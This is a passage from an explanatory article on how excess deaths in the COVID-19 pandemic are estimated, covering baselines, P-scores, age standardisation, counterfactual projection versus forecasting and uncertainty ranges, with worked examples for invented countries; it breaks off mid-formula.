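# How Excess Deaths in the COVID-19 Pandemic Are Estimated, and Why This Is Not Forecasting

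## What excess deaths are and why an expected number is needed

Excess deaths are the number of deaths from all causes in a period minus the number that would have occurred without a crisis, in this case the COVID-19 pandemic. Epidemiologists and demographers also call this excess mortality, and many of them prefer it to official COVID-19 counts as a measure of the pandemic's death toll. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates in *World Health Statistics 2026* that there were 22.1 million excess deaths worldwide from 2020 to 2023, compared with 7.0 million deaths that countries reported as COVID-19.

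The first number in the subtraction is a count of deaths recorded by civil registries, which arrives late and has large gaps in some countries. Analysts have to estimate the second number, called the expected number of deaths or the baseline, because no registry can record the deaths that would have occurred in 2020 without a pandemic. They base the estimate mostly on deaths in earlier years. Unlike a forecast, it can never be checked against an outcome that could prove it wrong.

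### Why analysts do not simply count COVID-19 deaths

A count of the deaths that doctors certified as COVID-19 needs no baseline, but it depends heavily on who got tested and on national reporting rules. Our World in Data's *Excess mortality during the Coronavirus pandemic (COVID-19)* explains that some countries reported only hospital deaths, some required a positive test, and others accepted a doctor's judgment that COVID-19 was the probable cause. For the United States in 2020, it gives 350,000 confirmed COVID-19 deaths and roughly 480,000 excess deaths.

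New York City had more than 24,000 excess deaths from 11 March to 2 May 2020, according to city health department figures cited in *Assessing Excess Mortality in Times of Pandemics Based on Principal Component Analysis* (Vanella, Basellini and Lange, 2020). Laboratories had confirmed close to 14,000 of these as COVID-19 deaths, and officials thought another 5,000 were probable COVID-19 deaths. Some 5,000 were classified as neither. A number of those people presumably had undiagnosed COVID-19. Others may have died because hospitals were full, or because they stayed at home with a heart attack. These indirect deaths belong in the pandemic's toll even though a COVID-19 test could not have identified them.

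The pandemic also prevented deaths, because people drove less and social distancing suppressed influenza. Simonsen and Viboud (2021) point out in *Mortality* that excess mortality is therefore a net figure that combines increases and decreases in deaths. They note that Japan, Finland, the Philippines and South Korea had negative excess deaths in the data up to mid-2021, meaning that fewer people died than the baseline implied, although some did die of COVID-19. For such countries, they consider the official COVID-19 count a more accurate measure of how many people the disease killed.

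Estimates of excess deaths also depend on the period they cover. If a frail person who would have died in October 2020 dies of COVID-19 in April instead, there is one more death than expected in spring and one fewer in autumn, so the two cancel over the whole year. Demographers call this mortality displacement. Because of it, the annual excess can be smaller than the number of people the virus killed, even if the estimate contains no errors.

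WHO separately estimates the deaths that the virus caused directly, whether or not they were reported. *COVID-19 Drops Out Of World’s Top 10 Causes Of Death* (Anderson, 2026) gives the latest figure as 14.7 million for 2020 and 2021 together. Subtracting this from the 22.1 million does not give the number of indirect deaths, because the 14.7 million covers one cause of death over two years, while the 22.1 million is the net change in deaths from every cause over four.

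### The calculation

The definition in symbols is short:

Excess deaths = observed deaths − expected deaths

To compare places of different size, analysts divide by the expected number. The result is the P-score, the excess as a percentage of expected deaths:

P-score = 100 × (observed deaths − expected deaths) / expected deaths

In an invented country, 115,000 people died in 2020 and analysts expected 105,000 deaths. The excess is 10,000 deaths and the P-score is 10,000 / 105,000, or 9.5%. A P-score of 100% would mean twice as many deaths as expected.

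Because the excess is a small difference between two large numbers, a small percentage error in the baseline causes a much larger percentage error in the excess. If the true expected number in the invented country were 1% lower, at 103,950, the excess would be 11,050 instead of 10,000. With only 107,000 observed deaths, the same 1% error would change the excess from 2,000 to 3,050. *Meaning and prediction of 'excess mortality'* (Gill, Kehler and Schneider, 2024) argues that almost any baseline will do in a severe local outbreak, but that comparing whole countries over a year or two requires far more precision, because the differences between them are often small.

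The reference period is the set of years whose data go into the baseline, usually 2015 to 2019 for COVID-19. The simplest baseline is the average number of deaths in those years. Gill and colleagues note that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, used a five-year average and that Eurostat, the statistical office of the European Union, used a four-year one. Suppose deaths in the invented country rose by 2,000 a year, from 95,000 in 2015 to 103,000 in 2019. The average is 99,000, so the 115,000 deaths in 2020 give an excess of 16,000 and a P-score of 16.2%. If the baseline instead continues the rise, it is the 105,000 used above, and the excess is 10,000. The difference of 6,000 deaths comes entirely from the choice of baseline.

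A five-year baseline is a compromise. De Nicola and Kauermann (2023), in *Estimating excess mortality in high-income countries during the COVID-19 pandemic*, call the choice "somewhat arbitrary" but give reasons for it. A single year is too erratic. Europe had low mortality in 2019, partly because influenza was mild, so a baseline built on that year alone would have exaggerated the excess that followed. Ten years would reach back to when medicine and living conditions were worse. When De Nicola and Kauermann shortened the period to 2017–2019, their excess estimates rose slightly and the ranking of countries hardly changed.

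### What moves deaths in an ordinary year

The rise of 2,000 deaths a year in the invented country can happen without an epidemic. Across the 31 European countries that Gill and colleagues studied, annual deaths rose about 30%, from 3.67 million in 1960 to 4.78 million in 2019, because the population grew and aged.

Ageing can do this quickly. In Germany the number of people aged 80 and over grew by about 25% between 2015 and 2020. As a result, ageing alone should add about 2% to German deaths every year, according to the federal statistical office, which De Nicola and Kauermann cite. The United States aged much more slowly over the same years, so the same simple average is less misleading there. Ageing is also uneven. The Second World War left many European countries with some unusually small age groups and some unusually large ones. When an unusually large group reaches its eighties, deaths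 rise faster than a straight line through earlier totals would suggest.

Death rates at a given age have meanwhile tended to fall as medicine and living conditions improved, which lowers the total. Each of the two effects has been the larger one at different times. Annual deaths in Germany rose until the mid-1970s, fell until the mid-2000s and have risen since, so a baseline that projects the wrong direction around a turning point will be inaccurate for several years.

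Deaths vary with the seasons. Vanella and colleagues analysed weekly death rates by age and sex in 19 countries, nearly all European, from 2000 to 2019. A single shared pattern accounted for 55% of the variation. It combined a peak every winter with a long decline in death rates that slowed over time. An estimate of excess deaths for April 2020 therefore has to compare that month with other Aprils.

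Influenza and heat are harder to allow for because they vary irregularly from year to year. Sprenger, Mulder and colleagues (1993), in *Impact of Influenza on Mortality in Relation to Age and Underlying Disease*, estimated that influenza killed more than 2,000 people a year on average in the Netherlands between 1967 and 1989. In February 1970, influenza accounted for 24% of all Dutch deaths. They looked for a dip in deaths after each epidemic, which would have meant the victims had only weeks to live anyway, but found none in their monthly data.

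The meaning of excess deaths also depends on how the baseline treats influenza. Sprenger and colleagues wanted to estimate the effect of influenza itself, so they fitted a statistical model to monthly deaths in the Netherlands and set influenza activity to zero to get their baseline. Most COVID-19 studies use a baseline that includes the usual amount of influenza, since 2020 would have had some without the pandemic. Gill and colleagues warn that the term "excess mortality" is used in both cases. Deaths in an average influenza winter are clearly above a baseline without influenza, but not above one that includes it.

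### Counts, rates and age-standardised rates

A death count is simply the number of people who died. Dividing it by the population gives the crude death rate, which removes the effect of population size but not that of ageing. To remove both, demographers compute a death rate separately for each age and then average these rates using a fixed set of weights, the age structure of some standard population. This is the age-standardised death rate:

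Age-standardised rate = sum over ages of (standard population's share at that age × death rate at that age)

The invented country illustrates the difference between crude and age-standardised death rates. Suppose its population stays at 11 million, with yearly death rates of 5 per 1,000 among people under 80 and 105 per 1,000 among people aged 80 or over. In 2015, the older group has 400,000 people, of whom 42,000 die. Another 53,000 die among the remaining 10.6 million, for a total of 95,000 deaths. By 2020, the older group has grown to 500,000, and 52,500 people die in each age group, for a total of 105,000. The crude death rate has risen from 8.6 to 9.5 per 1,000. The age-standardised rate, with the 2015 population as the standard, is still 8.6 because the risk of dying at any given age has not changed.

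Real death rates change over time, and methods differ in how they handle this. If rates at every age in the invented country had fallen by 1% a year, the expected number for 2020 would be just under 100,000 and the excess about 15,000 instead of 10,000. De Nicola and Kauermann adjust for age in fine detail but hold death rates at their 2015–2019 level, arguing that trends estimated from a few years are unstable. Gill and colleagues object that this kind of age adjustment ignores rising life expectancy, so the expected number may be too high and the excess too low. Both points are sound, and how much each matters depends on how fast death rates were actually falling in the country being studied.

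Age also complicates comparisons of excess deaths. The risk of dying from COVID-19 rises steeply with age, so countries with older populations tend to have higher P-scores, as Our World in Data cautions. Standardising excess death rates for age partly corrects for this. Health Policy Watch's *Zero for 52* (2026) reports that WHO found age-standardised excess death rates around 50% higher among men than among women. Without standardisation, the larger number of women at the oldest ages would make this difference less clear.

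### Why deaths vary more than chance alone

Even a perfect baseline would not match the deaths of a normal year exactly, so analysts need to know how much deaths normally vary around it. Many start from the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events. Its variance equals its mean, so for 105,000 expected deaths the standard deviation is the square root of 105,000, about 324. Roughly 95% of years should then fall within 635 deaths, or 0.6%, of the expected figure.

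Actual deaths vary much more than the Poisson model implies. Gill and colleagues estimate that yearly deaths depart from trend by an average of one to two percentage points, mainly because of influenza and heat waves, though this figure combines real fluctuation with error in the trend. For the invented country, that is between 1,050 and 2,100 deaths, compared with about 260 under the Poisson model. The model fails because deaths are not independent. For example, a bad influenza season raises the risk for millions of people at once. Statisticians call the extra variation overdispersion, and a Poisson range that ignores it would class many ordinary winters as abnormal.

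Some count models allow for extra variance, but De Nicola and Kauermann doubt that any standard distribution captures such shocks, so they don't use one. They compute expected deaths five times, once with each year's death rates from 2015 to 2019, and report the lowest and highest results as a plausible range. This range has the advantage of being based on observed death rates, but it has no stated probability, and five years may well include neither a very severe influenza season nor an exceptionally mild one.

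### A short history

People compared deaths with a normal level long before COVID-19. De Nicola and Kauermann trace the practice back to the Great Plague of London in 1665. According to Sprenger and colleagues, the English statistician William Farr introduced the idea of excess mortality in 1847, when he calculated the mortality expected for the season and attributed the surplus to an influenza epidemic. Farr estimated that about 45% of the deaths during the epidemic were related to influenza, with 3.5 further deaths for each one recorded as influenza. Sprenger and colleagues found 2.6 further deaths for each recorded one in the Netherlands more than a century later. Records miss such deaths because influenza often kills through heart or lung complications, which are then listed on the death certificate instead.

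In the early 1930s, Selwyn Collins and colleagues in the United States made the procedure systematic. For each week, they used the median death rate from a seven-year baseline as the expected value and counted anything above it during an epidemic as excess. In 1963, Robert Serfling replaced the median with a smooth seasonal curve fitted to past death rates. In 1974, Housworth and Langmuir added a probability distribution for deviations from such a curve, so that analysts could judge which were larger than usual.

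European countries later built routine monitoring on the same idea. The EuroMOMO network already had an early-warning system for unusual mortality when COVID-19 arrived. In 2020, Vanella and colleagues wrote that its model covered 23 countries by age group and used at most the previous five years of data for each baseline. EuroMOMO's graphs showed a general excess of deaths among people aged 15 and older from April 2020. Much of the press and many public websites began with plain five-year averages instead. Our World in Data did so until September 2021, when it switched to a baseline by Ariel Karlinsky and Dmitry Kobak that also accounts for the year-to-year trend in deaths.

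## How a counterfactual projection differs from a forecast

The baseline that Our World in Data adopted in 2021 projects each country's earlier deaths into the pandemic years. Forecasters do much the same, often with the same regression models, and a forecast and a baseline can be the same number. South Africa and Argentina released no death counts for the years before 2020, only a forecast for 2020 based on those years, so *Tracking excess mortality across countries during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Karlinsky and Kobak, 2021) used that forecast as the baseline. South Africa had about 160,000 excess deaths by late June 2021, so the forecast was far off as a prediction of how many people would die, but it may have been an accurate estimate of how many would have died without a pandemic.

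A counterfactual projection estimates what would have happened without the pandemic. This purpose determines which data analysts may use, which errors matter most and how wide the uncertainty range should be. Good forecasting practice can be a poor guide on each of these points.

### Two outcomes, only one of them observed

Statisticians who study cause and effect describe such problems with potential outcomes, meaning the outcomes that a person or place would have under each of two conditions. For one country in one period, let Y(1) be the number of deaths with the pandemic and Y(0) the number without it. Then

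Excess deaths = Y(1) − Y(0)

Civil registries count Y(1), and analysts replace Y(0) with the baseline, written Ŷ(0) because it is an estimate. The excess that they publish has two parts:

Y(1) − Ŷ(0) = [Y(1) − Y(0)] + [Y(0) − Ŷ(0)]

The left-hand bracket is the true excess and the right-hand one is the error in the baseline. We can calculate only their sum from the data. In the invented country with 115,000 observed and 105,000 expected deaths, the difference of 10,000 could be a true excess of 10,000 with a perfect baseline, or a true excess of 8,000 with a baseline 2,000 too low.

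Most studies of cause and effect estimate Y(0) from people or places that escaped the treatment, which is the general term for whatever cause is under study. This is hard to do for a pandemic. COVID-19 affected all of Italy, though unevenly, so *Local mortality estimates during the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy* had no untreated municipalities for comparison and built its counterfactual from deaths in 2015–2019 instead. In *Forecasted Treatment Effects*, Botosaru, Giacomini and Weidner (2024) examine this situation in general, and list global pandemics among the treatments that reach everyone. They explain that working without a comparison group avoids the need for assumptions about that group, but requires assumptions about how the treated places would have developed without the treatment.

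### What the estimate assumes

The main assumption is that the patterns in deaths before 2020 would have continued. Deaths could have been rising or falling, as long as the model captures the trend. Policy researchers call this kind of before-and-after design an interrupted time series. According to marginaleffects' *Interrupted Times Series*, a guide to a statistical software package, the design relies on "very strong assumptions" about the path before the event and is arguably harder to get right than a design with a comparison group.

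The estimate also assumes that nothing else unusual changed the number of deaths. Karlinsky and Kobak found two exceptions in 2020. They subtracted 4,000 war deaths from their estimates for Armenia and Azerbaijan, which fought over Nagorno-Karabakh that autumn, and corrected for an August heat wave in Europe. Both corrections assume the event would have happened without the pandemic. That assumption is safe for a heat wave, and plausible but impossible to prove for a war. Botosaru and colleagues point out that an unforeseeable shock hitting every unit after the treatment begins is especially harmful, because averaging over many units does not remove it.

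The data behind the baseline must not include the pandemic's effects. If a statistical office had updated a five-year average in the usual way, its baseline for 2021 would have included 2020. In the invented country, the 10,000 excess deaths of 2020 would then have raised the 2021 baseline by 2,000 and made the estimate of excess deaths for 2021 too low by the same amount. Gill and colleagues avoided this by using 2015–2019 for both pandemic years. The date when data unaffected by the pandemic end is slightly uncertain. Ruhm (2021), in *Excess Deaths in the United States During the First Year of COVID-19*, notes that the virus may have entered the United States as early as December 2019, but too few people died of it before March 2020 to matter for a national total.

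The counterfactual "no pandemic" must have one definite meaning. *Exponential Family Synthetic Controls* (2026), a statistical paper on estimating effects with comparison groups, lists this among its formal assumptions as "a single relevant version of the intervention". The pandemic consisted of the virus and everything people and governments did about it, so removing only the virus gives a different counterfactual from removing both.

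Nearly all estimates of excess deaths remove both. Knutson, Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating Global and Country-Specific Excess Mortality During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, which sets out the WHO method, call their baseline a "no-COVID-19" scenario. The excess over it therefore combines the effects of the virus with those of the response. In potential-outcome notation, with a separate entry for each, it is

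Y(virus, response) − Y(neither) = [Y(virus, response) − Y(response only)] + [Y(response only) − Y(neither)]

New Zealand felt the effects of the pandemic response with very little of the virus itself. Karlinsky and Kobak estimate that it had 1,900 fewer deaths than expected by early June 2021, when it had reported about 30 COVID-19 deaths. They attribute the shortfall mainly to social distancing, which suppressed influenza. In Peru, where they estimate 190,000 excess deaths by late June 2021, the virus caused far more deaths than the response could have prevented in this way. Most countries lie somewhere in between, and it is impossible to tell from an excess figure alone how much the virus and the response each contributed.

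Excess deaths don't show whether a particular policy saved lives, because the baseline excludes both the policy and the virus. Answering that question requires a counterfactual that includes the virus. *Identifying and estimating effects of sustained interventions under parallel trends assumptions* (2022) estimates how many people would have died in 43 US states if the states had kept their stay-at-home orders through June 2020. Two of its three statistical methods gave about 11,000 lives saved between April and June, with 95% ranges from just under 7,000 to just over 15,000. The third gave 4,100, with a range that included zero. The estimate depended heavily on the method, even though the counterfactual was precisely stated.

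### A different target, which nobody can check

A forecast is an estimate of what will actually happen, so a forecast of 2021 deaths made in mid-2020 had to allow for COVID-19. Suppose an insurer in the invented country expected 107,000 deaths from the usual causes and 8,000 from the pandemic, and so forecast 115,000. If 116,000 people then died, the forecast was accurate to within 1%. The baseline for the same year would have been 107,000, because it leaves out the pandemic. The actual number was 9,000 higher, and that difference is the excess the analyst set out to measure. Using the more accurate forecast as the baseline would have understated the excess as 1,000.

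By early 2022, the insurer could compare the forecast with the recorded deaths and improve its methods. The analyst can't check the baseline of 107,000 this way, because nobody can observe how many people would have died without the pandemic. An excess of 9,000 could come from a correct baseline in a moderately bad pandemic year, or from a baseline that was 4,000 too low in a milder year, when the true excess was 5,000.

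Karlinsky and Kobak checked their baselines indirectly by comparing them with deaths in early 2020, before the outbreaks began, and found close agreement in every country. This is useful evidence that the data were consistent and that the baselines started at about the right level. But a few weeks of agreement are only weak evidence that the baselines were right for the rest of 2020, and weaker still for 2021.

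Ruhm checked baselines for the United States against the size of past changes in annual deaths. Deaths there grew by an average of 1.65% a year from 2009 to 2019, rising in eight of the ten year-to-year comparisons and falling by more than 0.6% only once. Ruhm compared the baselines from four earlier estimates of excess deaths with actual deaths in the same months a year before. Three were lower, and he concluded that they were probably too low and the resulting excess too high. The argument is persuasive, particularly for the baseline that implied a larger fall than any in the previous decade. Still, it shows only that such a fall would have been unusual. Deaths did drop by 1.2% in one of those years, and nobody can rule out that they would have dropped again.

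### Which data a baseline may use

Forecasters can use anything they know when they make the forecast, and later information usually helps, but a baseline may use only information that the pandemic did not influence. The simplest way to ensure this is to exclude all data after a cutoff date. *Was there a COVID-19 harvesting effect in Northern Italy?* (2021), for instance, trained machine-learning models to predict deaths in each municipality "by using exclusively pre-pandemic information".

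A cut-off at the end of 2019 is stricter than necessary, since the first weeks of 2020 were still normal in most places. Italy had fewer deaths than average in January and February 2020, probably because influenza was mild, and *Estimating COVID-19 mortality in Italy early in the COVID-19 pandemic* used two methods that took this into account. Both produced lower baselines for the following months than the plain 2015–2019 average, and therefore a higher excess. Whether that is an improvement depends on what normally follows a mild winter. Low mortality may persist for some weeks, a pattern those methods relied on. But a mild winter also leaves more frail people alive, some of whom would have died later that spring.

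A counterfactual projection can also use data from after the outbreak, if the pandemic did not affect them. It must exclude post-treatment variables, which are quantities that the treatment, here the pandemic, changed. Influenza activity was one from the start, and population counts became one in later years because COVID-19 killed many of the oldest people.

### Influenza and temperature

Influenza has a large effect on deaths in most winters, so a forecaster would predict deaths better by using this week's influenza reports. A counterfactual projection should not use influenza reports from the pandemic, because it estimates deaths as if the pandemic had not happened, and the response to the pandemic suppressed influenza. Karlinsky and Kobak estimate that this suppression alone could lower a country's annual deaths by 3 to 6%. They based this partly on countries with little COVID-19, such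 as Australia and New Zealand, and partly on European countries where reported COVID-19 deaths in the winter of 2020–21 exceeded excess deaths.

Suppose that the 105,000 expected deaths in the invented country include 3,000 from influenza, that the pandemic prevented all 3,000, and that COVID-19 killed 13,000 people. Observed deaths are then 102,000 + 13,000 = 115,000. A baseline with the usual amount of influenza gives an excess of 10,000, which is the net effect of the pandemic. If the analyst instead sets influenza to its observed level of zero, the baseline drops to 102,000 and the excess rises to 13,000. This higher figure leaves out the 3,000 deaths that the pandemic prevented.

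A baseline meant to show the total effect of the pandemic should not include observed influenza, because there would have been an influenza season in 2020–21 without the pandemic. The best available guess is that it would have been an average one. A model for routine surveillance should include observed influenza if a health agency wants to know whether this week's deaths are unusual given how much influenza is going around. A surplus would then point to some other cause.

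Robben and Barigou (2026), in *A penalized distributed lag non-linear Lee-Carter framework for regional weekly mortality forecasting*, put both influenza and temperature into a baseline for France. They modelled weekly deaths among people aged 50 and over in 12 regions, using data from 1990 to 2019. In outline, the model is

log of the death rate = seasonal baseline + effect of temperature + effect of influenza

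where the seasonal baseline includes the long-term decline in death rates. Heat, cold and influenza can act with a delay, so the model lets temperature affect deaths for up to three weeks and influenza for up to seven. To assess the pandemic years, Robben and Barigou entered the temperatures and influenza rates that France actually had from 2020 to 2024. Among women in the three regions that they present, death rates rose clearly above the 95% range during the severe COVID-19 waves. In the age group 70–74, rates were still outside the range after 2022.

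Robben and Barigou write that conditioning on the observed values isolates the effect of COVID-19 and makes the assessment of excess mortality more accurate. This is reasonable if the aim is to estimate how many more people died than one would expect given France's actual weather and influenza. That figure should be closer to the number of people whom the virus killed, directly or through disrupted care, but in winters with little influenza it will be larger than the pandemic's net effect. The model also has to extrapolate, because its estimate of influenza's effect comes from three decades of ordinary winters and is applied to a winter with very little influenza. In addition, the French data record influenza-like illness, which doctors identify by symptoms, so the counts may include some COVID-19 patients.

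Temperature is much less of a problem. The heat wave of August 2020 would have occurred in France even without COVID-19, so the deaths it caused belong in the baseline. Entering the observed temperature removes a source of error without removing any of the pandemic's effect. *A framework for estimating and visualising excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Konstantinoudis, Gómez-Rubio and colleagues, 2022) likewise includes temperature among the predictors of expected deaths, in a case study of Italy in 2020. Karlinsky and Kobak's separate correction for the heat wave serves the same purpose in a model that has no temperature term.

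Analysts who include influenza in the model but still want to estimate the pandemic's net effect on deaths can set influenza to the level it would probably have had without the pandemic. Researchers who study deaths in wars and famines already do this with other variables. *A method for small-area estimation of population mortality*, which draws on an analysis of South Sudan, describes several ways to choose such values. Analysts can set war-related displacement to zero, because there would have been none without the war, and market prices to the local average from before the crisis. Where no earlier data exist, they can use values from comparable regions that escaped the crisis, and run best-case and worst-case versions to see how much the choice affects the estimate.

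Robben and Barigou could do the same for France with their model. When they tested it on 2015–2019, they ran it once with observed temperature and influenza and once with values simulated from earlier patterns. Their overall prediction score, on which lower is better, was 4.21 without either variable, 4.12 with simulated values and 4.02 with observed ones. Simulated influenza combined with observed temperature would suit an estimate of the pandemic's net effect. This version would presumably predict ordinary years slightly less well than the fully observed one, but it would leave out observed influenza, which the pandemic had altered.

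### Why unbiased can be better than accurate

Forecasters generally want small errors and will accept some bias, a tendency to predict too high or too low, if it makes the predictions less erratic. Botosaru and colleagues argue that this is the wrong priority when the goal is an average effect. Their method forecasts Y(0) for each unit from its own past, subtracts the forecast from the observed outcome, and averages the differences:

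Estimated average effect = average over units of [Y(1) − Ŷ(0)]

The average can be right even when the individual forecasts are poor, as long as the forecast errors have an expected value of zero across the units. Errors in opposite directions then tend to cancel, but a shared bias remains however many units there are.

An example with two methods and 30 countries makes the difference concrete. Method A is unbiased, and its errors have a standard deviation of 3% of expected deaths. Method B produces baselines that are 2% too low on average in every country, with a standard deviation of only 1% around that level. Assume for now that the errors in different countries are independent. The typical error for one country, measured as the root of the mean squared error, is

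Method A: 3%

Method B: √(2² + 1²) = 2.2%

Method B would win a forecasting contest. But averaging over all 30 countries shrinks the random part of the error by a factor of √30, or about 5.5. Method A is then typically off by about 0.5%, while B is still 2% too low. If the true average excess is 5%, A will usually give between 4% and 6%, and B will give about 7%.

For a single country, B may still be the better choice, because there is nothing to average over and 2.2% is less than 3%. B is also better for ranking countries. Its baselines are too low by about the same percentage everywhere, so the bias largely cancels when two countries are compared. The bias in real baselines is rarely so uniform. A five-year average, for example, is further off in a country that is ageing quickly.

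Method A's advantage depends on errors being independent across countries, which is doubtful for neighbours that share influenza seasons and heat waves. If the errors of any two countries had a correlation of 0.3, A's average over 30 countries would typically be off by 1.7%, not much better than B's 2.1%, and adding more countries would hardly help. This is why the condition that Botosaru and colleagues place on common shocks matters in practice.

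An analyst who knew that B was always 2% too low could also raise its baselines by 2%, which would make B better than A for every purpose. One reason to test baselines on earlier years is to estimate this bias. The correction works only if the bias in the pandemic years would have been the same as in the test years.

Botosaru and colleagues also show that simple trends fitted to each unit's own past, such as an average, a straight line or a curve, give unbiased forecasts under a wide range of conditions, even if the model does not describe the random movements in the data correctly. When the data contain a steady underlying trend, the fitted curve must be flexible enough to follow it. A five-year average assumes no trend, which is why it fell short in the invented country.

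The straight line has more random error, however. With five years of data and independent yearly deviations, the standard error of a five-year average is 0.45 times the standard deviation of a single year. For a straight line extended by one year, it is 1.05 times. If deaths in the invented country vary around their trend with a standard deviation of 1,500, the standard errors are about 670 and 1,570. The line is still clearly better here, because the average is 6,000 too low. In a country where deaths had barely been rising, the average could easily be more accurate.

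### What the uncertainty range should cover

The same figures show why two published ranges for the same baseline can differ. The standard error of 1,570 describes how well five years of data determine the average number of deaths that a year like 2020 would have had. Multiplied by 1.96, it gives a 95% range of roughly 101,900 to 108,100 for the expected count. But deaths in a particular year also deviate from the average. A range for the actual count in a 2020 without the pandemic has to include both sources of uncertainty:

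√(1,570² + 1,500²) ≈ 2,170

This gives a prediction interval of about 100,700 to 109,300. Both calculations treat the yearly standard deviation of 1,500 as known. Estimating it from only five years would widen each range considerably.

If 115,000 people died, it hardly matters whether the excess is calculated from the range for the average or from the prediction interval, because it is far from zero either way. The choice matters much more in a mild pandemic year with, for example, 109,000 deaths and an excess of 4,000. Using the range for the average, the excess is between about 900 and 7,100, which suggests a clear effect. Using the prediction interval, it is between about −300 and 8,300, which includes zero, so an ordinary bad winter could account for all of it.

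Knutson and colleagues draw bands of the narrower kind around WHO's expected deaths and explain that they are "for the mean function", so one should not expect 95% of observed months to fall inside them. A reader may wrongly take a month outside such a band as proof of abnormal mortality. Karlinsky and Kobak calculate the variance of their excess estimate by adding the uncertainty of the baseline and the random noise that the pandemic weeks would have had anyway. For Germany they estimate 39,000 excess deaths by June 2021 with a standard error of 17,000, which only just passes their threshold for a difference from zero. Even this standard error may be too small, because their calculation treats the noise as independent from week to week, a limitation they acknowledge. A severe influenza season raises deaths for many weeks in a row, and such errors add up instead of cancelling.

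The narrower range suits a comparison with an average year without the pandemic. The prediction interval is appropriate for asking how many more people died than would have died that particular year without the pandemic, or whether a year was abnormal. Gill and colleagues used 95% prediction intervals to check for abnormal years and found that German deaths had exceeded the upper limit in 1975 and 2002, two years with no remembered epidemic or disaster. We would expect deaths to exceed the upper limit of a correct 95% interval once or twice by chance in the 55 years tested, so these two results don't suggest a faulty method.

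Ruhm regards very narrow ranges as dubious for this kind of estimate, given how much deaths vary from year to year. He cites a US estimate by Woolf and colleagues with upper and lower limits that differed by less than 0.4%. Ruhm's own 95% range runs from about 598,000 to 696,000 excess deaths between March 2020 and February 2021. Neither range accounts for the possibility that the model is wrong. Ruhm chose his model by how well it fitted the earlier data, and his range does not show how much a different choice would have changed the result.

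### How much tests on earlier years can establish

Some demographers nevertheless treat the baseline as an ordinary forecasting problem, with good reason. Predicting the next twelve months of deaths in February 2020 was the same task as in any earlier February. If expected deaths mean the deaths of a typical year, given what analysts knew just before the outbreak, then a baseline is a short-term forecast that assumes no extraordinary event. Analysts can test a model by fitting it to data up to some earlier year and comparing its prediction for the next year with the recorded deaths. Gill and colleagues think every method should pass such a test before anyone applies it to current figures.

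Researchers can test a projection method on past data to see whether it tends to predict too low, how large its errors usually are, and whether its 95% ranges contain about 95% of the outcomes. There is little reason to trust a model for 2020 if it fails in ordinary years, and such tests have found substantial biases in several popular baselines. Botosaru and colleagues recommend a similar check, in which researchers pretend the treatment began earlier than it did and see whether they find an effect where there should be none. They describe a result near zero as reassuring, and as a lack of evidence against the assumptions.

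Such tests cannot show whether 2020 and 2021 would have resembled the test years without the pandemic. Italy may have had more frail people than usual in March 2020, because Europe's mortality was low in 2019 and the influenza season in early 2020 was mild. Deaths there might therefore have risen above the trend even without COVID-19. A model that predicted ten earlier years very accurately could still miss this, because few of those years followed two mild winters in a row. Accuracy one year ahead is also little evidence that a baseline for 2023 is accurate, since that baseline extends four years beyond its last data.

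## Models that extend a country's own past

A baseline that uses only a country's own deaths has to hold something constant between the reference period and the pandemic, such as the yearly number of deaths, its yearly increase, the death rate, or the way deaths are spread over the year. These choices give different baselines even when earlier deaths follow a perfectly regular pattern.

### Three baselines for one country

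In a second invented country, deaths rise by 1,000 a year, from 100,000 in 2015 to 104,000 in 2019. The population grows by 200,000 a year, from 10.0 million to 10.8 million, and reaches 11.0 million in 2020. That year 115,000 people die.

The average count gives

Expected deaths = (100,000 + 101,000 + 102,000 + 103,000 + 104,000) / 5 = 102,000

A linear trend fits a straight line to the yearly totals and extends it:

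Expected deaths in year t = c + β × t

The usual fitting method, least squares, picks the c and β that minimize the sum of the squared distances between the line and the data. Here the line passes through all five points with a slope of 1,000 and reaches 105,000 in 2020. Gill and colleagues use this method, after scaling leap years down to 365 days.

The third baseline averages death rates instead of deaths. The yearly rates are 10.00, 9.90, 9.81, 9.72 and 9.63 per 1,000 people, with an average of 9.81. Multiplying this by the 2020 population gives

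Expected deaths = 9.81 per 1,000 × 11.0 million ≈ 107,900

| Baseline | Expected deaths in 2020 | Excess deaths | P-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average count | 102,000 | 13,000 | 12.7% |
| Linear trend | 105,000 | 10,000 | 9.5% |
| Average rate | 107,900 | 7,100 | 6.6% |

The 2015 to 2019 average is 3,000 deaths below the linear trend for 2020 because it matches the trend's value for 2017, the middle year, and deaths grow by 1,000 a year. For 2021 the gap would be 4,000. In a country where deaths were falling, the average would be too high.

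The average rate accounts for population growth but not for the fall in the death rate. The linear trend gives 105,000 expected deaths in 2020 among 11.0 million people, or 9.55 per 1,000. The average rate is about 0.27 per 1,000 higher, which adds 2,900 expected deaths. A straight line fitted to the five rates accounts for both changes and gives about 104,900 expected deaths, almost the same as the line fitted to the counts.

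The best baseline depends on why the death rate fell. If most of the new residents were immigrants in their twenties, they added many people but few deaths, and the rate would have kept falling as more arrived. The linear trend would then be close to the truth. But a rate can also fall by chance over five years if influenza is severe at the start and mild at the end. In that case, the average rate may be the better guess.

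Chance can badly distort a trend fitted to only a few years. Gill and colleagues point out that many European countries had unusually many deaths in 2015 and unusually few in 2019, which flattened the lines fitted to those years. Suppose the invented country had 2,000 more deaths in 2015 and 2,000 fewer in 2019. The five-year average would still be 102,000, but the slope would drop from 1,000 to 200 deaths a year. The baseline for 2020 would then fall from 105,000 to 102,600, and the estimated excess would rise from 10,000 to 12,400, close to the 13,000 obtained by using the five-year average as the baseline.

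When German deaths changed direction, Gill and colleagues' five-year trend line overshot, most clearly around 1970, while the five-year average adjusted more smoothly. A longer reference period makes the trend line more stable but slower to follow a real change.

### From years to weeks

An annual baseline can't show when people died, so most excess-death trackers work with weeks or months. The simplest weekly baseline is the average for the same week in earlier years. *An open-sourced, web-based application to analyze weekly excess mortality* (Németh, Jdanov and Shkolnikov, 2021) lists the Office for National Statistics in England and Wales, the *New York Times* and the *Financial Times* among the users of this baseline. The 52 weekly averages add up to the annual average, so the weekly baseline lags behind a trend as much as the annual one does.

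Németh and colleagues also offer a model that fits a separate straight line for each week of the year. With a five-year reference period, each line is fitted to only five points, so a bad influenza outbreak in the third week of 2015 would tilt that week's line downward and make the expected number of deaths for the third week of 2020 too low.

Karlinsky and Kobak avoid this by using one slope for the whole year. *Covid-19 related excess mortality*, which applies their method to separate age groups, gives the model as

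D(t, Y) = α(t) + β × Y + ε

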